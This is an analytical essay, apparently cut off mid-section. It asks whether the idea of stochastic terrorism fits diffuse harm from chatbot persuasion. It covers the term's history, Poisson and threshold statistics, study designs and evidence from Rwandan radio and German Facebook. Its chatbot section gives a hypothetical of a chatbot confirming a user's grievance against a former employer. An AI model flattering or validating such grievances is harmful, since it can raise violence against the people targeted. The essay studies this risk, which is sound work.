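# Stochastic terrorism as a model for diffuse harm from AI persuasion

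## What stochastic terrorism means and how its three roles fit together

Stochastic terrorism means publicly demonising a target in a way that makes violence by unknown people more likely, without ordering an attack. In statistics, a stochastic process is one whose individual outcomes can't be predicted but whose overall pattern follows a probability distribution. For example, a broadcaster who describes a group as a mortal danger week after week can help lead a listener they have never met to attack it. Scholars usually describe three roles: an originator, who sends the message; amplifiers, which repeat and spread it; and receivers, who take it in and may act on it.

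The idea of stochastic terrorism developed around television, radio and social media, but it also raises the question of whether a chatbot that never tells anyone to attack could still make attacks more common. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, some of them about their fears and grudges. If chatbots made each person very slightly more likely to turn violent, there could be real victims without any single conversation looking like a cause. Chatbots could also have no effect, or calm more people than they inflame. Whether the stochastic terrorism model helps to tell these possibilities apart depends on what it claims, and its history is a bit muddled.

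### Where the term came from

Accounts of stochastic terrorism usually begin with insurance. Gordon Woo worked for Risk Management Solutions, a firm that models catastrophes for insurers. *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (Woo, 2002) explained that until the attacks of September 11, 2001, supply and demand set the price of terrorism cover, with little actuarial calculation. Woo wanted to treat terrorism more like hurricanes or earthquakes, as a hazard whose frequency and cost could be estimated. The proposed uses were financial, including a catastrophe bond tied to workers' compensation claims after an extreme attack. Investors in such a bond lose money if a specified disaster happens.

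In a 2003 paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Woo looked at how publicity after an attack might affect the timing of later ones. Small Wars Journal's *The Buffalo Shooter, Stochastic Terrorism, and How to Counter It* describes much the same sequence, in which an attack brings media coverage and public debate about the attacker's ideas, and these inspire further attacks.

Many later authors wrongly credit Woo with inventing the term, according to Nederveen, Zürcher and colleagues (2024) in *Van woorden naar daden* ("From words to deeds"), a review that the research institute RAND Europe carried out for the Dutch government. Woo built a stochastic model of terrorism rather than a model of stochastic terrorism.

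The current meaning dates from 2011. Shortly after a gunman wounded the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in Tucson, Arizona, an anonymous blogger writing as G2Geek published a post about stochastic terrorism on the left-leaning site Daily Kos. The post defined it as the use of mass communications to stir up lone attackers, whose violence is "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". In this account, the terrorist is the speaker, and the attacker is more like a missile that the speaker launches. In *Stochastic terrorism*, a critical study of the concept, Angove (2024) finds the post somewhat polemical (it compared Osama bin Laden's methods with those of Fox News hosts) but credits it with setting the outline nearly everyone has since followed.

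Three years later, G2Geek (2014), in *Stochastic Terrorism G2Geek replies*, added the words "deliberate or reckless" to the definition and gave an invented example. A spokesperson for al-Qaeda emails 1,000 followers a link to a video that urges each of them to kill one person. Three hundred watch it, and thirty of them, who have never met, each commit a murder. G2Geek then changes the story one piece at a time. The video moves to YouTube, where 300,000 people see it. The command to kill becomes talk of a duty to destroy infidels. Finally, a domestic demagogue with a network programme replaces the spokesperson.

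The example shows clearly how the order can be removed while the rest of the structure stays. But G2Geek assumes, without giving a reason, that the killings would continue once the wording softened, and this is the claim that most needs proof. G2Geek also doesn't comment on how much less potent the video has become per viewer. Thirty killers among 300 viewers is one in ten, while thirty among 300,000 is one in ten thousand, a thousandfold drop.

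The criminologists Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij introduced the term to academic work in their 2017 book on lone-wolf terrorism. They kept most of the blogger's wording but specified that the violence must be ideologically motivated. In a passage that Nederveen and colleagues quote, they compare the process to an archer who shoots a hundred arrows and hits the bull's-eye once. The archer needs many arrows but no skill, and nobody could have predicted which arrow would hit. The bull's-eye stands for the one consumer of the message who uses it to justify violence. The image is useful, but it makes the outcome look like pure luck, when much presumably depends on what the listener is already like.

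Hamm and Spaaij also count Islamic State propaganda, which openly calls for killing, as stochastic terrorism. Most later writers, including Molly Amman, a former FBI profiler, and J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, reserve the term for speech that stops short of such a call. This narrower sense is the relevant one for chatbots, since a chatbot that plainly told a user to kill someone would pose a simpler problem. Writers also disagree on other points, including whether the speaker must intend the violence and whether truthful criticism can qualify. The term has become popular despite these disagreements, and Angove notes that searches for it on Dictionary.com rose by 63,389 per cent after a mass shooting in Texas in 2019.

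### From speech to attack

Amman and Meloy explain how stochastic terrorism works in *Stochastic Terrorism and Incitement to Violence* (2021), and they restate and extend their account in a later book chapter, *Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset*. They treat stochastic terrorism as a process rather than a single event.

Stochastic terrorism starts when a charismatic public figure, or an organisation with good channels of communication, speaks in hostile terms about a group or a person. The speaker has a political or social goal and presents it as good for society, such as winning the presidency to keep the country out of the hands of dark forces. News outlets and social media users repeat the message until the audience comes to see the target as degraded and eventually as less than human. Someone in that audience, unknown to the speaker, reacts with anger, contempt or disgust,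 perhaps combined with private fears. At a moment nobody else can foresee, this person decides that violence is justified and necessary to prevent a disaster. Amman and Meloy call this the personal tipping point. The person then carries out an attack, which the speaker can disown because they never asked for one.

The hostile speech often follows a script of threat, fear and solution. The speaker describes a danger, persuades listeners that it is close and will affect them personally, and offers a solution that tends to involve supporting the speaker. Much of the script's force comes from urgency, which makes voting or going to court look too slow. A receiver may come to see an attack as self-defence, which, according to Amman and Meloy, spares the attacker the discomfort of acting against his or her self-image. They concede that harmless political speech uses the same devices, because leaders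 of every kind try to rally people around a shared goal. So finding the script in a text does not show that the text is dangerous.

Speakers can also convey a meaning without stating it, which linguists call implicature. Amman and Meloy's oldest example is the murder of Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, in 1170. Henry II, furious with Becket, asked whether no one in his household would deliver him from this turbulent priest. Four knights went to Canterbury to arrest Becket and killed him when he refused to come quietly. No one has been able to show that Henry gave an order. Implicature gives speakers plausible deniability, because if the result is embarrassing, they can cancel the violent reading by adding "I was joking" or "I meant at the ballot box".

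The Becket story illustrates implicature well but the whole process of stochastic terrorism rather poorly, because the king was talking to his own household. He had no mass audience, and nobody had to carry his message to strangers.

The medieval case lacks the reach and speed of modern media. Amman and Meloy coined the term "rhetorical accelerationism" for the way social media spread persuasive language faster and further, both within and between platforms. They rely on a study of Twitter which found that users were 70 per cent more likely to repost false news stories than true ones, and that true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. These figures measure how stories spread, not how many readers believed them or acted on them.

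To explain how a message with no instruction in it can move someone to act, Nederveen and colleagues use reasoned action theory, which the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen first set out in the 1960s. According to the theory, people's intentions depend on what they believe about an act, what they think others think of it, and (in the version Nederveen and colleagues use) how much pressure they feel to go ahead.

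Speech can change all of these without containing a command. In one of the review's cases, the politician Geert Wilders repeatedly called Sigrid Kaag, a Dutch minister, a witch in posts to a very large following. Wilders gave no order, but the posts may have changed how his admirers thought a respectable person could treat Kaag, and that could make threats more likely. The theory has some success with ordinary behaviour; one study that the review mentions used it to explain how often people with diabetes brush their teeth. It is much less certain how well the theory applies to a decision to attack somebody, which hardly anyone ever makes.

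### Byron Williams, Glenn Beck and the Tides Foundation

Hamm and Spaaij took several of their examples from G2Geek's original post. Of these, writers on the subject most often return to the case of Byron Williams, who set out in 2010 to kill people at two organisations in the San Francisco area: the Tides Foundation, which funds progressive causes, and the American Civil Liberties Union. According to G2Geek, highway police stopped Williams for erratic driving before he got there and arrested him after a shootout. G2Geek reports that a jury convicted him on all counts in April 2014 and that he was sentenced to 401 years and four months.

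The originator in this case was Glenn Beck, then a host on Fox News. Angove, citing Hamm and Spaaij's book, reports that Beck attacked the Tides Foundation 29 times in the 18 months before Williams set out, and G2Geek places two of those attacks in the final week. Fox News was the amplifier, since it carried the programme to a national audience. Beck was in a way an amplifier too, because much of the amplification came from his repeating himself. Williams was the receiver. People close to him described him as an avid viewer, and he named Beck as his main source for some of his beliefs about the two organisations. G2Geek does not report a single call by Beck to attack anyone. That is fairly good evidence that Beck made none, because G2Geek would like to see broadcasters such as him in prison and so had reason to report one.

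The case fits the model well up to this point, but it cannot show that Beck's programmes caused an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The evidence that they influenced Williams's choice of target is decent, because few people outside charitable funding would have had any reason to think about the Tides Foundation. The evidence that they made him willing to kill is much weaker. If he was already prepared to shoot strangers, he might have attacked someone else without Beck's programmes. In that case, Beck's words influenced whom he attacked without adding to the number of attacks that year. This difference matters a lot for any claim about rates, and we cannot settle it from a single case.

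Williams's testimony also needs care, because an attacker who credits a famous broadcaster may be describing a real influence or may be looking for someone to share the blame. Nederveen and colleagues raise the same doubt about participants in the storming of the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, some of whom said they had been following Donald Trump's wishes. G2Geek's account also includes no disavowal by Beck, though disavowal is part of Amman and Meloy's sequence.

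### Neighbouring ideas

People often use "stochastic terrorism" loosely for things that already have names. The closest is probably incitement, in which a speaker urges others to break the law and which, unlike stochastic terrorism, is a legal category. Amman and Meloy point out that a speaker can be guilty of incitement in the United States even if no violence follows, so long as the speaker intended violence and it was likely. On their account, stochastic terrorism requires no intent but is incomplete until somebody attacks. Nederveen and colleagues disagree that an attack is required. They reason that if the concept is about raising the probability of an attack, that probability can rise without an attack taking place.

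In copycat violence, the attacker is inspired by an earlier attack. In *The Contagion and Copycat Effect in Transnational Far-right Terrorism*, Kupper, Christensen and colleagues (2022) traced textual links between far-right attacks in the United States, New Zealand, Germany, Norway and Sweden by examining manifestos, live-streams, online announcements and writing on weapons. Copycat violence is closer to Woo's original interest in publicity than to G2Geek's interest in demagogues, but the boundary is blurred because a killer's manifesto is also a hostile message with a large potential audience.

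Radicalisation is a change in a person, who comes to hold extreme views and may come to accept violence in support of them. Friends, recruiters or time in prison may radicalise someone without a public figure's involvement, and many people who radicalise never hurt anyone. Stochastic terrorism describes an effect on an audience as a whole, so the term can apply to broadcasts that reach a million viewers even if nobody can identify the viewer whose mind they changed.

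Finally, "lone wolf" terrorism describes the attacker. Craciunas and Muro (2025) quote a definition of a lone wolf as someone who acts alone, without belonging to an organised group or taking formal direction from one. The label doesn't cover what the attacker had been reading or watching. It can also mislead, because researchers have found that violent loners are seldom cut off from an extremist milieu. Nederveen and colleagues think the idea of stochastic terrorism could help correct the outdated picture of the isolated attacker.

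### RAND Europe's case against the name

The Dutch review is also the most thorough critique of the concept. Nederveen and colleagues identified 63 relevant publications, interviewed eight academic experts and studied three cases in depth: the Capitol attack, the 2022 threats against Kaag, and the 2019 attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. Looking back, they could draw a plausible link between hostile public talk and the violence or threats that followed, but they could not establish a causal link in any of the three cases.

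The Halle case was weak even on plausibility. Björn Höcke, the politician whose words might have played a part, belonged to the party Alternative for Germany (AfD), but the attacker's antisemitism was much more extreme than the party's rhetoric, and his radicalisation was more directly linked to anonymous online message boards. The review acknowledges that it is limited by its deliberate choice of cases in which violence or threats had followed. Such cases cannot show how often similar speech leads to nothing, and the review notes that even dehumanising language usually does not lead to violence.

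Both halves of the term have drawn criticism. "Stochastic" suggests a known probability distribution. A forecaster can base a 25 per cent chance of rain on records of similar days, about a quarter of which had rain. Hostile speech has no such records, and Nederveen and colleagues doubt that anyone could compile them, because so much depends on context. "Terrorism" is a very grave label for speech that may be legal or sarcastic and may not have led to any attack. Nederveen and colleagues worry that people in power could use the label to discredit or silence opponents. They advise against using the term, although they found no replacement that covers the whole process. Angove leans towards "stochastic violence", which addresses only the objection to "terrorism".

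These are good objections to the name, but they don't affect the underlying claim that some kinds of speech lead to more attacks than would otherwise happen. The word "terrorism" fits chatbots especially badly, because much of the harm that people fear from them, such as an assault on a relative or a neighbour, has no political aim. The objection to "stochastic" is more serious here. If nobody can estimate how much a broadcast adds to the risk of violence, then applying the model to chatbots has the same problem.

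### Chatbots and non-directive output

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The company that builds the model then trains it further to answer questions helpfully and decline dangerous requests. The chatbot generates each reply based on the user's message and the conversation so far, and no employee writes or checks the reply before the user sees it. The most popular chatbots each have hundreds of millions of users, a far larger audience than Beck ever had on Fox News.

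Nederveen and colleagues call the originator a "broadcaster" rather than a "sender". A broadcaster addresses many people at once and gets only slow, indirect feedback such as ratings or shares, while a sender typically addresses one person and expects an answer. A chatbot can reach many people, as a broadcaster does, but it talks with each of them individually, like a sender.

Developers try to prevent their models from giving explicit instructions, which tell a particular person or audience to commit a harmful act. The harder cases involve non-directive output, which contains no explicit instruction but may confirm, justify or intensify a belief or grievance. Suppose a user writes that a former employer has turned the whole town against him. A reply urging him to hurt the employer would be an explicit instruction. A reply agreeing that the pattern looks deliberate, and adding that anyone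 would be furious, would be non-directive output. A long, sympathetic list of the employer's offences, written at the user's request, would be too. Either reply might leave him angrier and more certain than before. A reply that offered innocent explanations for the town's behaviour would also contain no instruction, but it would not feed the grievance and might reduce it. Technical help with a weapon is a separate problem because it concerns what people are able to do more than what they want to do.

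It is not obvious who or what would fill the three roles in a conversation of this kind, or whether a message that exists in only one copy can have an amplifier at all. The original model, in the narrower sense that leaves out open calls for violence, assumes the following:

1. A public figure or organisation puts out a hostile message.
2. The message has a target, a person or group that it presents as dangerous or contemptible.
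3. Media outlets, social media users or the originator repeat the message until a great many people have met it, often more than once.
4. The originator does not know which of those people might act, and has no dealings with them.
5. The message contains no instruction to attack.
6. Attacks become more frequent than they would have been without the message, even though nobody can say in advance who will commit them or when.

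## What it means to raise the background rate of harmful acts

If hostile speech makes attacks more frequent but nobody can say who will attack, its effect is on probabilities. The classic example of events that are, in G2Geek's phrase, "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable" is death by horse kick in the Prussian army. In 1898 Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz published records showing that horses killed 122 soldiers across ten army corps over 20 years, an average of 0.61 per corps per year. Nobody could have predicted who would die next, but someone who knew only that average could have calculated that, of the 200 yearly records, about 109 would show no deaths, 66 would show one and 20 would show two. The actual numbers were 109, 65 and 22.

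### Expected counts and the Poisson distribution

The background rate of a harmful act is the number of such acts to expect per person, or per population, in a given period. To get the figure for a population, add up everyone's individual probability of committing the act:

λ = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

Here p₁ is the first person's probability for the year, N is the number of people, and λ (lambda) is the expected count. A million people with a one-in-a-million risk each contribute one expected act, as do a hundred people with a one-in-a-hundred risk each. The sum is correct even if people influence each other, as long as each p is the person's overall probability, including those influences.

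The expected count is an average over many imagined repeats of the same year, and the actual count varies around it. If acts are rare and people act independently, the count closely follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k acts is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

The formula is easiest to derive when everyone has the same probability of acting, λ/N. The chance that nobody acts is then (1 − λ/N)ᴺ, which for a large population is almost exactly e^(−λ). For k acts, there are about Nᵏ/k! ways to choose the k people, and each choice has a probability close to (λ/N)ᵏ × e^(−λ). Multiplying these two expressions cancels N and gives the Poisson formula. Unequal probabilities give nearly the same answer as long as each is small. So λ alone determines how likely each yearly total is, but it can't be used to identify who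 the attackers will be.

In a Poisson distribution with an average of λ, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is the square root of λ. A city that averages three attacks a year has a standard deviation of about 1.7. It will have no attacks in about one year in 20, and six or more in about one year in 12, so attacks can double from one year to the next without any change in the underlying risk. A country that averages 1,000 attacks a year has a standard deviation of about 32, or 3 per cent of the average.

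*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), a paper mostly about war, breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity of the attacks. Technical help with a weapon would mainly affect the success rate and severity, while a chatbot that confirmed someone's grievance would mainly affect the attempt rate. A test of the stochastic terrorism model should therefore count failed and foiled attempts too, because better policing could otherwise hide a rise in the number of people who try. Kempkey and colleagues think AI help with planning will probably increase both attempts and successes, but they stress that they are judging the direction of the change, not its size.

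### Relative risk and the probability of causation

Relative risk (RR) is the rate of an outcome among people exposed to something divided by the rate the same people would have had without it. An RR of 1 means no effect, 1.02 means a 2 per cent rise, and 0.98 means a 2 per cent fall. Nobody can observe the same people both with and without the exposure, so researchers use a comparison group, and this is where most mistakes occur. People who tell a chatbot about their enemies may well be more dangerous to begin with than people who ask it for recipes. If they committed more violence, that would be weak evidence that the chatbot was the cause.

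The probability of causation is the chance that a given act by an exposed person would not have happened without the exposure. The usual formula is

Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose 100 people in an exposed group would have attacked someone anyway, and the exposure raises the number to 150, a relative risk of 1.5. Fifty of the 150 attacks are extra, so the probability of causation for any one attack is one in three. That probability reaches one half at a relative risk of 2, a level that matters in some lawsuits.

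The formula works only if the relative risk reflects a real effect of exposure, rather than a difference in the kind of people exposed, and if exposure prevents no attacks. If a chatbot provoked 30 attacks and talked other users out of 20, the total would rise by only 10, and the formula would understate how many attacks the chatbot had provoked.

The formula also misses changes in an attack's timing or victim. If a conversation brings an attack forward from December to June, the yearly total stays the same and the formula gives zero, although the conversation clearly made a difference. The result is also zero if the conversation changes only the victim, as Glenn Beck's programmes may have done in the case of Byron Williams.

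Finally, the result is an average over everyone exposed. A group's relative risk of 1.02 could mean that everyone's risk rose by 2 per cent, or that risk rose by 20 per cent for a tenth of the group, who started at average risk, and not at all for the rest. In the second case, the probability of causation would be about 17 per cent for attackers in that tenth and zero for the others.

### An invented example

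The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and, without it, would commit 1,000 serious violent acts a year. A susceptible 1 per cent, or ten million people, would commit half of them. Each susceptible person's yearly risk of committing such an act would then be one in 20,000, compared with about one in two million for everyone else.

Suppose the chatbot raises the susceptible group's risk by 2 per cent and has no effect on anyone else. The expected number of attacks from the group rises from 500 to 510 a year, and the total rises from 1,000 to 1,010. That is ten more attacks a year, or one for every million susceptible users.

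Ten extra attacks a year is small compared with the standard deviation of about 32. If two worlds were identical except that only one had the chatbot, that world would have more attacks in any given year only about 58 per cent of the time. Over T years, the extra attacks add up to 10 × T, while the standard deviation of the total grows more slowly, to about 32 × √T. The extra attacks reach two standard deviations, a common rough standard for ruling out chance, after 40 years.

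Even 40 years is optimistic, because it assumes that researchers know the original rate exactly and that nothing else changes it. If they had to estimate the rate from earlier records, they would need 80 years of data from before the chatbot and 80 from after. Even then, the test would detect a real effect of this size only about half the time.

Examining individual cases would not help much either. For any attack by someone in the susceptible group, the probability of causation is 10/510, or about 2 per cent, so the odds are 50 to 1 that the attack would have happened anyway. An investigator who cleared the chatbot in all 510 cases would be wrong only ten times but would miss every attack the chatbot caused.

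Larger effects take much less time to detect, since doubling the effect cuts the time needed to a quarter. If the chatbot raised the susceptible group's risk by 20 per cent, it would cause 100 extra attacks a year, and the same two-standard-deviation signal would appear in about five months. A steady number of attacks is therefore decent evidence that the chatbot has no large effect, but almost no evidence that it doesn't have a small one.

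The example also leaves out any good the chatbot does. If it lowered everyone's risk by 1 per cent, perhaps by calming people down or persuading them to get help, it would prevent about ten attacks a year and cancel the increase. The claim that chatbots make violence more common therefore depends on the net rate, and a list of attackers who had talked to chatbots could not settle it, because nobody can list the attacks that didn't happen. But even if the net effect were zero, the developer should still try to remove the harmful part, because the people attacked would be different from the people spared, and a better chatbot might keep the benefit without the harm.

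### Small shifts in the average person

The 2 per cent rise was an assumption. In a threshold model, everyone has some level of willingness to commit violence, and those above a fixed threshold act. A tiny change in the average person's willingness can then produce a rise much larger than 2 per cent. Amman and Meloy's "personal tipping point" is a similar idea, but they don't quantify it.

Suppose that willingness to attack follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that people act if they are more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average. About one person in a million is over that threshold, which gives roughly 1,000 attackers among a billion users. If everyone's willingness then rose by 0.05 standard deviations, equivalent to about three and a half millimetres in men's height, the share of people above the old average would go from 50 to 52 per cent, but the number over the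 threshold would rise by about 28 per cent, or about 280 extra attackers.

This happens because a bell curve falls more steeply, in proportion to its height, the further out it goes. Hardly anyone is above a threshold set 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, but the group within 0.05 standard deviations below it is more than a quarter as large as the group above it. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations moves that whole group across.

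This result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. In distributions with heavier tails, extreme values are less rare and the curve falls more gently. For each distribution, the comparison below sets the threshold so that one person in a million starts above it, then applies the same shift of 0.05 standard deviations.

| Assumed distribution | Threshold, in standard deviations | Rise in attackers | Extra attackers per 1,000 |
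|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.75 | 28% | about 280 |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | 9.3 | 7% | about 73 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (power-law tail) | 59 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |

So the same average change could produce hundreds of extra attacks or almost none. Nobody knows which curve is closest to the truth, and surveys are unlikely to reveal it, because a survey of a few thousand people will rarely include anyone who is one in a million. People's statements about violence are also a poor guide to their actions. *Big Polarization, Small Violence*, a study of political violence in the United States, begins by noting that a significant share of Americans say they are willing to use violence against political opponents, but that it is unclear how far such attitudes lead to attacks.

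The threshold model also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, but a chatbot might move some people toward the threshold and others away from it. A wider spread can increase the number of people who cross the threshold even more than a higher average can. The model shows that a negligible average effect doesn't guarantee a negligible effect on rare acts, but it can't show that chatbots have a large effect.

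The model helps explain why persuasion experiments are not sensitive enough to rule out harm. An experiment with about 3,200 people in each group could typically detect an average shift of 0.05 standard deviations. But assuming a bell curve, the 1 per cent overall rise in the invented example corresponds to a shift of only 0.002 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about two million people in each group, and the experiment would still measure only willingness.

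### When attacks come in clusters

The Poisson distribution assumes that people act independently, but often they don't, because one attack can inspire another. Suppose that each attack leads on average to 0.2 further attacks, which can themselves inspire more. Each original attack then produces an average of 1 / (1 − 0.2), or 1.25, attacks, including itself. The ten extra attacks in the invented example would become 12.5. Copycats would increase the harm, but they would also make yearly totals more erratic and the harm harder to notice.

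A war, a recession or one heavily publicised killing can also change many people's risk at once. Suppose such events make the expected count vary from year to year, with a standard deviation of 100 around its average of 1,000. This variation adds to the ordinary Poisson noise, so the variance of the yearly total (its standard deviation squared) rises from 1,000 to 1,000 + 100², or 11,000. The standard deviation rises from 32 to about 105, and the 40-year wait becomes 440 years.

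Forecasts of armed conflict provide some evidence of clustering. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) find that simple models based only on recent past events match or beat more complicated ones in several countries, and that adding structural variables often helps little or makes the forecasts worse. This is consistent with violence in one month making violence in the next more likely. The pattern may not hold for lone attackers, who don't persist from month to month as armies and militias do. A good forecast also doesn't identify a cause. If hostile rhetoric had contributed to last month's attacks, a model based on those attacks would already include some of its effect, so adding a measure of rhetoric might seem useless.

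Model updates are an unusual source of clustering. A developer can change the model behind a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people in a single day, so a fault in the new version affects all of them at once. Even a serious fault might not stand out, though. If an update raised the susceptible group's risk by 20 per cent and the developer withdrew it after two months, there would be about 17 extra attacks. The standard deviation for a two-month period is about 13, even before counting the variation from wars or copycats. The developer does at least know exactly when the update started and ended, which is rarely true of a change in political rhetoric.

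### Computer models and Kemper's objection

Researchers sometimes simulate events that are too rare to study directly. In *The Mathematics of Political Mayhem*, Molle (2025) proposes a computational model for predicting what Molle calls stochastic violence. The model continues Woo's use of Markov processes, in which the chance of moving to each possible next state depends only on the present state. In a simple version, a society might be calm, tense or violent, with a fixed chance each week of moving from one state to another. Molle suggests that such modelling, combined with policy measures, could improve early-warning systems and help reduce some kinds of political violence.

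The Markov assumption makes the calculations manageable, but it is a strong one. Two weeks that count as equally tense get the same forecast, even if one follows a sudden scandal and the other follows a year of daily demonisation. A modeller can avoid this by including history in the state, but that creates many more states, each of which needs its own estimates. Because attacks are rare, there may not be enough data for those estimates.

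Agent-based models simulate individual people who meet and influence one another. Weisburd, Wolfowicz and colleagues (2024) recommend them in *Using Agent Based Modelling to Advance Evaluation Research*, drawing on a model of recruitment to terrorism from Proton, a project funded by the European Union. They argue that a simulated population can be as large as the researcher likes, which solves the problem of having too few attacks to compare, but insist that the model also needs a strong theory, realistic data and a check against real-world outcomes. That check is the difficult part for AI persuasion. A programmer can simulate a billion chatbot users and count the extra attacks very precisely, but the count depends on how much the programmer assumed a conversation changes a user, and only real outcomes can show whether that assumption was right.

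Bart Kemper, a forensic engineering researcher at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, argues more generally in *AI and Stochastic Terrorism* (2022) that many non-technical uses of the term lack quantitative causation and risk resting only on the accuser's word. A Google Scholar search found 22 uses of the term up to 2019 and 108 from 2020 to 2022, many of them about Donald Trump. Kemper contrasts groups such as al-Qaeda, which encourage attacks and claim credit for them, with public figures who deny any connection to an attack and may condemn it. Popular usage treats these figures as though they intended the violence.

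In a later article (2025), Kemper describes what proof might require in a particular case. Investigators would probably have to analyze the attacker's social media activity with machine learning, and they would need validated models and a stated margin of uncertainty to separate one speaker's influence from everything else in the attacker's life.

Kemper is right that the popular cases lack an estimate of relative risk. Nobody has estimated how much Beck's programmes raised the chance of violence among viewers, and without such an estimate, "statistically predictable" is only a figure of speech. But an effect may exist even if nobody has measured it. In the invented example, the chatbot causes ten attacks every year, and several generations of researchers could fail to prove it. Kemper's objection is strongest against naming a culprit for a specific attack, which takes much more evidence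 than showing that a rate has gone up.

### Comparisons that could detect an effect

Nobody can rerun a year without chatbots, so researchers have to find people or periods that differ in their exposure to them and in little else. A staggered release, in which a developer launches a model in some regions several months before others, lets researchers compare how the rate of violence changes in each. The regions still waiting show roughly what would have happened without the model, including the effects of any war or recession that affects all the regions. The comparison would be misleading if the developer launched first in places where violence was already rising, or if many people in the waiting regions found another way to get access.

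Randomly choosing which accounts get access would deal with the first of these problems but would not remove the noise. If half of the billion users in the invented example had the chatbot and half did not, researchers would expect 505 attacks a year in the first group and 500 in the second. The difference would take about 160 years to reach two standard deviations.

Withdrawing a model allows the opposite test. If violence rose in each region soon after the launch and fell after the withdrawal, coincidence would be a much less convincing explanation than for either change alone. If violence didn't fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because users might have switched to a rival chatbot or kept the beliefs they had already formed. *Big Polarization, Small Violence* similarly examines what happens around six major political triggers, using 126 weeks of records from ACLED, an organisation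 that logs political violence. Weekly records like these would also help in studying a model's launch or withdrawal, although they would miss attacks with no political aim.

Researchers could also run a case-control study, comparing the chat histories of people who committed attacks with those of similar users who did not, to see how often the chatbot had endorsed a grievance in each group. This suits rare events because it doesn't require following millions of people until a few act. If half of the comparison group had received such endorsements, a few dozen attackers might be enough to detect a doubling of risk, but detecting a 2 per cent rise would take about 40,000. The main danger is that people already planning violence would bring up their grievances more often and so receive more endorsements, even if the endorsements did not affect what they did.

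A final option is to count something more common than attacks. If there were 100 threats for every attack in the invented example, there would be 100,000 threats a year, and a 1 per cent rise would be more than three standard deviations after one year, if the threats were independent. Threats are also harmful in themselves. But they are a good substitute for attacks only if whatever raises one also raises the other. A chatbot that helped people put their anger into words, for example, might lead to more threatening messages and fewer assaults.

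## Whether hostile broadcasts raise the rate of violence

### Hate radio in Rwanda

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure how a broadcast affects violence. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called Tutsis cockroaches and urged its Hutu listeners to exterminate them. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby, and a village's position relative to the hills presumably had little to do with how its people felt about Tutsis. The study therefore treated reception as close to random and compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative area.

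Yanagizawa-Drott measured violence by the number of people prosecuted for violent crimes committed during the genocide, about 509,000 in all. Prosecutions were 12 to 13 per cent higher when a village's radio coverage was one standard deviation higher. He attributes about 51,000 prosecutions, or 10 per cent of the total, to the station. More people also joined militia attacks in villages whose neighbours within ten kilometres had reception. This spillover explains about 16,000 of the militia prosecutions, compared with 6,000 from direct exposure. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a much less extreme station, had no detectable effect, so radio access in general probably doesn't explain the results.

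Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of violence because fewer Tutsis were left to testify where more had died, which would hide some of the effect. Yanagizawa-Drott also used a survey of about 2,400 households and found that more of their children had died where RTLM reception was better. The additional deaths were mainly among sons, which fits the killers' targeting of males.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor guide to who was listening. In 1991, 34 per cent of Rwandan households owned a radio, but the reception data imply that only about 20 per cent of people could get a signal. People may have carried radios up to the fields or listened at a neighbour's house. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. Danning also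 tested Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model with and without radio reception, using villages that had not been used to fit it. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more participants 64.4 per cent of the time with reception included and 64.5 per cent without it.

Both points are less damaging than they look. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the difference between those villages and the ones with good reception would shrink, and the study would probably understate the effect. A real 12 per cent effect on participation can also add almost nothing to a prediction if villages differ enormously for other reasons.

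Danning also reports a result by the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm that is harder to dismiss. Nyseth Brehm compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. Yanagizawa-Drott made a different comparison, but if the broadcasts spread violence from village to village, the effect should be visible in larger areas too.

The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them. This is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's view that the radio persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face. Straus also argues that the messages mattered only in a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot disprove this, since every village in the comparison was already in the middle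 of a genocide.

The bigger problem for the stochastic terrorism model is that RTLM explicitly told listeners to kill, sometimes said where to find particular victims, and made it clear the new government would not punish the killers. Before April 1994 its programmes were closer to the model, presenting Tutsis as a mortal threat without openly calling for their extermination. But the same villages received both kinds of programme, so the study cannot separate the effect of months of demonisation from the effect of the later orders.

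### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) studies 3,335 incidents against refugees in Germany between January 2015 and February 2017, from vandalism to arson and assault. It measures how heated the online conversation was each week by counting the posts containing the word "refugee" on the AfD's Facebook page, and measures each municipality's exposure by the share of its residents who were active on that page. It then tests whether attacks rose more in high-exposure municipalities during heated weeks.

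Bochum and Hannover are about one standard deviation apart in their use of the AfD page. The model predicts that the difference in attacks between two such cities would grow by about 35 per cent of the average attack rate from a quiet week to a heated one.

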